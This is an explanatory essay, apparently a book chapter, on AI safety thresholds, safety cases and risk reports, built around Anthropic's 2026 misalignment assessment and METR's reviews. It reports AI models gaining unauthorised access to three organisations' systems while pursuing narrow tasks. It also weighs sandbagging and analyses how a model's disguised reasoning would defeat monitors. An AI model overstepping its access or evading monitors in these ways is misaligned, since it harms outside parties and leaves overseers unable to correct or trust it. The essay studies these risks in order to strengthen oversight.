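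METR read the private version of the report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private report's figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

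The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its broader study of Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. With a range this wide, honest evaluators can disagree about whether a company has crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought Anthropic already had.

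A better threshold would specify what to do while experts disagree about whether it has been reached. For example, Anthropic could have promised to act once there was a one in four chance that the factor had reached 2.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubling. This is sensible, since evidence of faster progress is available only after the research has happened. But Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic meant, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts, so outsiders can't check the decision.

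Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The company's plan for this threshold includes logs, tests and security research but not a pause, so its strongest action that month went beyond what the threshold required.

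### When to move a line

Mowshowitz thinks that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also thinks the developer would act on an obviously dangerous model that hadn't technically crossed one. He still wants companies to keep their commitments when a threshold seems badly drawn, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons why its crossing shouldn't count. A commitment adds little to the company's own judgement if the company keeps it only when it still agrees with it.

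However, evaluators learn things that the people who wrote the threshold didn't know. Suppose a developer promises to stop selling a model once it can solve every puzzle in a hacking test, and later finds that such models can't break into real networks. Keeping the promise would deprive hospitals of a useful defensive tool for no benefit. Mowshowitz also accepts that if companies could never loosen a rule, they would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants the bar for changes to be much higher than it is now, especially when a company has a model ready to release.

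A change to a safety commitment can fix one problem and still weaken the commitment. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed tests that might miss what a model could do. Rushed testing was a real problem, but the longer interval also gave new abilities more time to appear between tests.

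The best protection is probably to separate a change in a threshold from the decision it affects. A developer could apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. It could also report results for the next few models under both the old and new wording. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, readers would know that the rewording made the difference. Anthropic publishes its old versions with the changes marked, which makes this comparison possible, but its policy allows a new version to take effect the day it is published.

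### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI examined how much such policies commit companies to. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

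The team also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The typical company could therefore triple its score by copying its competitors. The largest gap is in governance, where companies can follow long-established practice in other industries. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero.

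No company scored 25% or higher on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many frameworks rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to fill this gap. If a company hasn't stated the risk it will accept, outsiders can't tell whether its capability thresholds are strict enough, or whether a revision has weakened them.

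Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. They mostly set thresholds for familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe no process for finding new risks. An unidentified risk has no threshold, so a model can pose more of it without triggering any action.

The scores measure what companies have written, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. They also reflect SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain, since one of the study's authors had helped develop the standard behind the criteria. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, which added regular risk reports but dropped the promise to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever competitors did. Stelling and colleagues had already found that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, and warned that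 this could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

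## Safety cases: arguing from the evidence to a conclusion about risk

After setting a threshold, a developer has to show that its model stays below it. Companies in other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK first formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service.

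A safety case depends on the stated use of the AI model. A hospital might safely let a model draft letters but not run its backups, so it would need a separate case for each use.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "releasing this model would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks". Nobody can test that claim directly, so the writers divide it into subclaims, and divide those again until each is narrow enough to support with a test result, a record or an expert's judgement. They often draw the claims and evidence as a tree to show which evidence supports which claim.

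Good writers also state what would defeat each subclaim. Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop 95% of amateurs who ask for help with an attack. One possible defeater is a platform where the filters aren't running. If Anthropic had written down that defeater for its biological weapons filters and assigned someone to check for it, the eleven-month gap on its contractors' platforms might have ended much sooner.

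### A case that a model can't carry out an attack

The simplest kind of safety case is an inability argument, which holds that a system is too weak to cause the harm even if it tries. Goemans and colleagues (2024), from GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The developer identifies routes to harm ("risk models"), uses them to derive safe stand-ins for the steps of an attack ("proxy tasks"), decides how to run the tests, and connects the results to the safety case's main claim. In the ransomware gang example, a short version might look like this:

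| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The gang could do serious harm only if the model took over a network alone or got a member past a difficult step | Records of past attacks and interviews with security specialists | An attack by a route that isn't on the list |
| A model able to do either would pass the proxy tasks | People who can carry out such attacks pass the tasks | A model fails the tasks but breaks into a realistic network |
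| The testers helped the model as much as the gang would | Scores stopped rising as the testers added time and money | A user gets much better results with new tools |
| The model failed the tasks | Logs of every attempt | Signs that the model failed on purpose |

The top claim depends on all four subclaims. A developer makes much the same assumptions when it treats a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety, but in a safety case each assumption has its own evidence, and a critic has to say which one is wrong.

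The second defeater has a close real-life parallel. GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's hardened targets, and a developer could have based an inability argument on that failure until the same model took over Zero Energy. The developer could still have argued that a network with active defenders was safe, but that narrower claim would have needed new tests.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a broader inability argument, in which a developer names several dangerous capabilities as red lines and presents evidence that its system crosses none of them. The paper warns that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems. Once a model has crossed a red line, as the best models had in cybersecurity by late 2026, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards would stop the harm or that the model wouldn't attempt it.

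### Anthropic's case on misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combines all three kinds of argument. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, the most capable of which were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in these models, after safeguards. It first sets aside two parts of the total. One is misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model. Claim 8 rates this risk as low, because it would be hard to insert such a flaw without anyone noticing and few people would have a motive. The other is harm outside the eight pathways, which Anthropic covers in Claim 7. It then splits the rest into the categories from its definition of misalignment:

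remaining risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Each term is itself a product:

probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm not mitigated

Anthropic rates these factors in words. Most of its numbered claims put a limit on one of them.

| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since it has already occurred | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
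| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls the split an accounting identity, which is true by definition but not obviously useful, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. One benefit is that Anthropic can't accidentally leave out an awkward kind of misalignment, because any misalignment that arises naturally within the eight pathways has to fall into one of the three rows.

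The empty cell in the table is a weakness. Pervasive misalignment in a capable model could do enormous harm, so the expected harm may not be small even if the probability is very low. Claim 3 therefore has to be much stronger than if another claim limited the damage.

#### How Anthropic supports each term

For known misalignment, Anthropic argues that the bad behaviour it has seen came from models trying too hard to finish a task, and that it has found no sign of hidden aims. Real events have weakened this argument somewhat. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after the risk report, attributes the summer's attacks on real computer systems partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, two alignment problems that Anthropic had described in earlier system cards. So this was known misalignment, and it had harmed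 outsiders, although not catastrophically. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks during AISI's tests when it published the risk report.

Claim 3, on unknown pervasive misalignment, has four supports:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
- When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their bad behaviour was not subtle.
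- The training of Mythos 5 and Model 2 probably didn't produce misalignment that stayed hidden until release.
- The alignment tests gave such misalignment many chances to show itself.

Claim 4 rests on parallel but less confident arguments about context-dependent misalignment. Another argument is that a model would have to do many things right to cause a catastrophe by one of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so.

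Claim 5 is that Anthropic would probably catch a misaligned model before a catastrophe. For most harms from internal use, the reasoning is that the model would have to try many times, monitors would cover some of those attempts and detect at least one, and staff would then act.

Suppose a plan takes 50 harmful steps, monitors see 80% of the model's work, and they recognise one in ten of the harmful steps they see. The chance of catching at least one step is

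1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.1)⁵⁰ ≈ 98%

Even a weak monitor is therefore effective against a long plan, but it has only an 8% chance of catching a plan that takes one step. Anthropic acknowledged this difference in its 2025 pilot report, where it found strong reassurance against harms that require avoiding detection reliably over a long period, and less against harms from one-off actions.

The calculation assumes that each step has an independent chance of being detected. If the monitor can't recognise this type of sabotage, it will miss all 50 steps. Mowshowitz also doubts that staff would recognise the danger after a detection. They already see and tolerate some kinds of misbehaviour, so they might mistake an early step in a dangerous plan for more of the same.

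### Why most of the claims rest on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. This claim is not in the table, but it supports most of the claims that are. The main evidence for it is that the models do badly on tests of their ability to reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave.

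In its other arguments, Anthropic repeatedly infers that a problem is probably absent because it saw no sign of one. That inference works only if a misaligned model would have left signs. For example, earlier models' clean records support Claim 3 only if those models couldn't have hidden severe misalignment. Similarly, Claim 5 needs monitors to recognise at least some harmful steps. If a model disguised its work so well that monitors recognised one harmful step in a thousand instead of one in ten, the chance of catching the 50-step plan would fall from 98% to 4%.

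In Anthropic's February report, Claim 1 was about prior expectations: experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. The claim about covert capabilities now comes first. This order is better because how strongly experience with earlier models counts as evidence depends on what those models could have hidden.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true over time. Besides objecting that a model could hide such abilities in tests, he worries that the claim relies heavily on reading what models write while they reason. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that it had exposed this reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of the text.

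### If Claim 1 is false

Anthropic accepts that if Claim 1 failed, many of its other claims would too. Several factors would then rise together, so the total could rise a lot. In the following invented figures, a harm of 1,000 represents a major catastrophe.

| Misalignment | Risk if Claim 1 is true | Risk if Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 1 × 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5 | 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 45 |
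| Unknown context-dependent | 0.1 × 100 × 0.3 = 3 | 0.4 × 100 × 0.9 = 36 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

If Anthropic were 90% sure of Claim 1, the expected total would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18. Half of that comes from the 10% chance that the claim is wrong. A developer in this position would reduce its estimate more by finding better evidence for Claim 1 than by improving the arguments that depend on it.

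A model that can hide its intentions may still be unable to carry out a catastrophe, so the capability argument in Claim 4 would partly hold. Anthropic also has barriers that don't depend on noticing bad intentions, including security around the model's weights and sandboxes for its agents. These would make escape harder, although Mowshowitz is unconvinced that they could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out.

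Claim 6, that the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, is the weakest. Mowshowitz objects that if Anthropic had failed to detect the misalignment, the company probably wouldn't have mitigated it either. Each factor in the product has to be conditional on the previous ones, so the fraction not mitigated should describe a case where every test has already missed the problem. Monitors similar to those tests would probably do badly in that case.

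Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a very low risk from natural misalignment within the eight pathways, but rated the risk "low" because it was uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company also raised its overall misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

### METR's verdicts on two of Anthropic's cases

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them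 to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety case that rests on limited capabilities goes out of date quickly. Almost four months passed between the report's cut-off date and the release of Mythos 5.2 in November. If METR's trend held, the length of task that the best models can complete roughly doubled in that time. METR agreed mainly because capabilities were limited, and that reason weakens with each more capable model. If it had agreed because the safeguards were strong, some of its confidence could have carried over to the next model.

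METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict on a different part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

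METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. After Anthropic proposed changes to the section, METR published an updated review alongside the original.

In both reviews, METR accepted the conclusion but found the case for it inadequate. A bad argument can have a true conclusion. However, a developer will use much the same argument for its next model, and an argument that can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one will eventually lead to a wrong conclusion. A regulator should therefore judge the case as well as the conclusion.

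### Writers who look for confirmation

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. They start with the claim that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it, which makes them more likely to overlook evidence against it.

The standard cautionary example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the key dangers. It also found that the people involved had treated the case as paperwork to complete, and had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

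Defenders of safety cases reply that an engineer with no written case can be just as biased, and that nobody else can then find the mistake. Stating defeaters also helps, particularly if a second team is assigned to look for them. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment and published the review in the report, including the concern that training might have taught models to do well on the alignment tests without making them safer. That criticism is worth considering whoever makes it, but if Claude had found nothing wrong, this would have been weak evidence, since a misaligned model might not point out the flaws in a case for its own safety.

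In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that checking companies' safety cases is the wrong priority for now. She says the companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about the risk, test them in many ways and publish the evidence.

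This answers the confirmation problem better than a review of the developer's text, because the investigators choose the questions. But someone still has to combine their findings into a decision about a particular model, and any careful attempt will closely resemble a safety case. The two methods also work well together, since outsiders could investigate each defeater in a developer's case as a hypothesis.

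### Ten subclaims at 95%

Another objection is that a long argument can't support much confidence. Suppose a top claim needs ten independent subclaims, and the writers are 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Being 95% sure of the top claim would require being about 99.5% sure of each subclaim. Hardly any evidence about AI systems justifies that much confidence.

The 60% figure assumes that the subclaims are independent, which is often wrong. If all ten were always true or false together, the writers could be 95% sure of all of them. If no two were ever false at once, the figure would be 50%. Writers who don't know how the subclaims are related can only say that the figure is between 50% and 95%. The remainder is the chance that the argument fails, in which case the model might still be safe, as with a failed capability test.

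A better reply is that not every subclaim is necessary. Some arguments fail if any subclaim fails, while others succeed if at least one subclaim is enough to establish the conclusion. The four supports for Claim 3 are closer to the second kind. If each had an independent 50% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, so adding subclaims increases confidence in this case.

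Shared assumptions limit this gain. If all four arguments depend on Claim 1, and Claim 1 is 90% likely to be true, the probability falls from 94% to 0.9 × 94%, or about 84%. Adding more arguments that depend on Claim 1 could never raise it above 90%. A reader of a safety case should therefore worry more about which subclaims everything else depends on than about how many subclaims there are.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

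Anthropic's arguments often rely on staff not having seen a problem. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely staff were to see the problem if it existed. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and they search its records and find nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a tendency, the probability falls to about 1%. If it had a 10% chance, the probability falls only to about 9%.

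The attacks on real systems that Anthropic found only in old transcripts are a good example. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office cites the company's account that the earliest attack took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The quick automated search used to collect those transcripts had missed another set with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which came to light only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR.

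These models did not need covert capabilities. Their actions were in the transcripts, but nobody had looked at the right ones. Claim 1 can therefore be true while a model's misbehaviour goes unnoticed for months. The case also needs a subclaim that a competent person or system examines the records soon enough to act.

A lack of reported problems is better evidence of safety when many people would have noticed a problem and had reason to report it. For example, METR argued that many people outside Anthropic were using Opus 4.6, and if it could automate a whole field of research, some of them would probably have discovered this and talked about it.

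A company can best address this in its internal monitoring by measuring the chance of detection, as AISI did for its cheating monitor. Staff can plant examples of sabotage in the records without telling the people who run the monitors. If the monitors find 40 of 50 planted examples, a search that finds no real sabotage is moderately strong evidence against sabotage of that kind. The test provides much weaker evidence about a model that hides its actions better than the staff hid the examples, so even with a good detection rate, the company must establish Claim 1 in some other way.

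## Risk reports: describing risk to the people who decide

After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. The working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100. Managers estimated 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* couldn't show which estimate was right, because even with a 1 in 100 chance of losing a shuttle on each flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

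A number can be badly wrong, as the managers' figure was. But because both groups gave numbers, Feynman could see that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand. If both had called the risk "low", they would have seemed to agree. AI developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words like "low".

### What a decision maker needs

In the earlier hospital example, the director has to decide whether to keep using the AI agent that manages backups, and "the risk is low" isn't much help. A more useful report might contain the following (the figures here are invented).

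| What the director needs | What the evaluators could write |
|---|---|
| The claim | The agent could switch off the log of its actions and damage the backups before staff noticed |
| Likelihood and size | About 0.2% a year; the hospital could lose weeks of records |
| Confidence | Low: the chance that the agent tries is mostly expert judgement, so the risk could be anywhere from 0.02% to 1% |
| What would change the estimate | Any attempt to switch off the log, or a new version of the model |
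| Options | Keep a second log that the agent can't reach, which would cut the risk to a tenth for $50,000 a year, or take the agent off the backups |

The estimate is very uncertain, but the director may still be able to decide. The second log cuts the risk to a tenth, wherever in the range the true risk lies. If the log is worth buying even when the risk is at the bottom of the range, nobody needs to narrow the estimate first.

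Anthropic met some of these needs in its February 2026 risk report, which explained what would change its view of sabotage by AI models. Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything the models did and the models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks. It would consider serious harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight. The report gave a number for the size of the harm Anthropic had in mind, such as a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but not for the likelihood of sabotage.

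Risk disclosures for investors list what could go wrong but don't show which risks deserve the most attention. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies list such possibilities partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have good reason to include almost everything.

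### How people read probability words

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant a probability of about 65%, but he then found that colleagues who had agreed to the same words meant anything from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, tried to avoid such confusion by defining its terms. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" meant one below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked people what probability they thought sentences from the report conveyed. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the official definitions. Their answers also varied with their ideology and their views on climate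 change.

Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pull towards 50% (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers next to the words. Budescu recommended this format in a paper for an IPCC (2016) meeting in Oslo. Authors could also narrow the range when their evidence allowed, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)" instead of the default 60% to 85%.

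US intelligence agencies now have a fixed scale too, but it differs from the IPCC's.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

An event with a 15% probability is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues built new scales from how people already use such words, and readers understood the new scales better than the official ones.

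None of this would be enough for AI catastrophes, because the official scales don't distinguish between very low probabilities, where the important differences lie. NASA's engineers and managers could both have described their estimates as "exceptionally unlikely". A scale for catastrophes would need terms that each cover a tenfold range, such as one for probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and another for 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

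Even a numerical range doesn't specify what the probability measures. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics, which rest on different ideas of probability. Dethier concludes that the IPCC's likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to some method. AI developers have no record of catastrophes to count, so their risk ratings mostly express somebody's degree of belief. It would help readers to know whose belief it is and how much other informed people disagree.

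### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's February report has a summary table that covers four risks. The version below is condensed.

| Risk | What Anthropic believed about its best model | Safeguards | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Staff use it heavily, but it has no dangerous, coherent goals | Monitoring, security controls and alignment audits | Very low but not negligible |
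| Automated research | It does long software tasks well but is far from fully automating research | Checks on its abilities and goals | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | It knows a lot of biology and chemistry | Filters, jailbreak bounties, vetting of exempt users and security controls | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of these weapons | It can't yet help well-resourced groups make them | Checks on its abilities | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

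The format is good because a reader can see what each rating depends on. The rating for known weapons relies on several layers of safeguards, while the one for automated research relies almost entirely on the model being too weak.

The ratings themselves are harder to interpret. "Very low but not negligible" could mean a higher risk than "very low", or the same risk with a reminder not to ignore it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic used the phrase in its pilot report to mean that the models did "not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe. Readers still have to guess what counts as significant. The fourth rating is the most informative because it includes a statement of confidence.

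### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low". This category differs slightly from the sabotage category rated in February, though most readers compared the two ratings. The August category excluded innocent mistakes by models, which the February one had included along with deliberate harm. The August report also covered more capable models. The narrower definition would tend to lower the rating and the more capable models would tend to raise it, so even an unchanged rating would not have shown that the risk was unchanged.

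New evidence emerged after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. AISI disclosed Mythos 5's attacks on 4 August, and the risk report came out on 14 August. Anthropic cited these disclosures and its own uncertainty as reasons for the higher rating but, according to The Next Web, also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low".

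A reader who sees only the two ratings can't tell whether the models have become more dangerous or the assessors less sure. Suppose "very low" means an annual risk below 0.1%, and "low" means 0.1% to 1%. If the models had become ten times as dangerous, the estimate might have risen from 0.05% to 0.5%. But the assessors might instead have kept 0.05% as their best estimate while accepting a 10% chance that their whole argument was wrong, in which case the risk would be 3%. The average would then be

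0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 3% ≈ 0.35%

Both cases count as "low", but more dangerous models need stronger safeguards, whereas if the assessors may be wrong, the most useful step is to check whether they are. Anthropic's explanation fits the second case better, although the incidents were also evidence about how its models behave.

Claude's review of the risk assessment disclosed that the higher rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This is the sort of disagreement that Feynman found at NASA, and a decision maker would want to know how wide it was. Anthropic could have asked its senior staff for separate estimates and published the range without revealing any secrets about its models.

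The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons also rose to "low", but this was because of the eleven months without filters. Anthropic now thinks "low" was already the right rating in February, so this change corrects an earlier mistake, while the other reflects new doubt about an argument. Someone who saw only the ratings might conclude that both dangers had grown since the winter.

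### Errors in the retelling

Most people learn about a risk report from a summary, which can contain errors. The category with the raised misalignment rating concerns contributions to a catastrophe, and in February Anthropic had judged the potential impact of sabotage to be nearly as great as that of the worst dangers it considers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described the category as covering "smaller hazards", and said Anthropic disclosed the attacks in June instead of July. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated both errors three days later.

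Another error appeared on an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The machine-written summary in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) claimed that Anthropic would not release Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains without intending to release them. A government official who relied on the summary could wrongly conclude that the company had found the model too dangerous to release.

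Developers can't prevent every mistake by journalists or their software, but the error about "smaller hazards" would be harder to make if each rating included the size of the harm as well as its likelihood.

### System cards, risk reports and legal filings

A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, and customers and researchers use the card to learn what the model can do and how the developer tested it. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have adopted system cards unevenly. The cards can also arrive late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Because a system card accompanies a release, a model that a company uses only internally, such as Model 2, may never get one.

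Anthropic designed its risk reports partly to fill this gap. They come out every three to six months, cover both internal and public models, and assess safeguards as well as capabilities. The company can also publish an update between reports, as it did in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview.

Laws add further documents, some of which the public never sees.

| Document | Main reader | When | Content |
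|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Customers and researchers | When a model is released | Tests and safeguards for that model |
| Anthropic's risk report | The public and the company's own leadership | Every three to six months | Risk from all models and safeguards together |
| Model report under the EU's Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | By the time a model goes on the market, with later updates | How the provider assessed and reduced the risks, and why it considers them acceptable |
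| Transparency report under California's SB 53 | The public | When a new or substantially changed model is released | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
| Internal-use summary under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | Assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |

The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

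California's law took effect in January 2026. Besides these reports, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework "clearly and conspicuously" (as quoted by METR) and comply with it. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. After amendments, it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

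"Catastrophic" can have different meanings in these documents. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident involving an AI model in certain ways could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic uses the word in its plain sense, for harms such as the destabilisation of global systems, and handles the legal definitions in separate documents. If an AI agent carried out a cyberattack by itself and did $5 billion in damage, the attack could well meet California's definition even though it fell outside Anthropic's main concerns. A "low" rating in Anthropic's risk report therefore doesn't show that the risk is low under the law's definition.

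None of the three sets of rules requires a numerical probability, and the law may discourage one. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor could compare a published estimate of 0.01% with a company's internal estimate of 1%, but would find it much harder to show that "low" was false, so a lawyer might advise the company to write "low". Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a range of probabilities and explicitly protecting honest estimates that turn out to be wrong.

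### Reporting the tests behind a rating

Readers need to see the individual tests to check a rating, but developers often publish too little about them. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, companies and non-profits. The standard covers how a test relates to a threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's best performance, what results they got, what they compared those results with, and how they reached their conclusion.

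In the biological weapons trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, participants scored 25% without AI and 63% with it. To interpret that gap, readers need to know how many people took part, what sort of attacker they represented, how the graders awarded points and whether the model's safeguards were switched off. They also need to know what score would have led Anthropic to a different conclusion, because a test that could not have changed the decision provides little support for it.

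A developer could follow STREAM perfectly and still report a poor test, because the standard measures disclosure, not the quality of the test. But readers could then see that the test was poor.

Companies have done badly on broader measures of disclosure. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, though the researchers have since changed some of the criteria. The index covers subjects such as training data as well as risk, so it's only a rough guide to the quality of risk reports.

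### What to leave out

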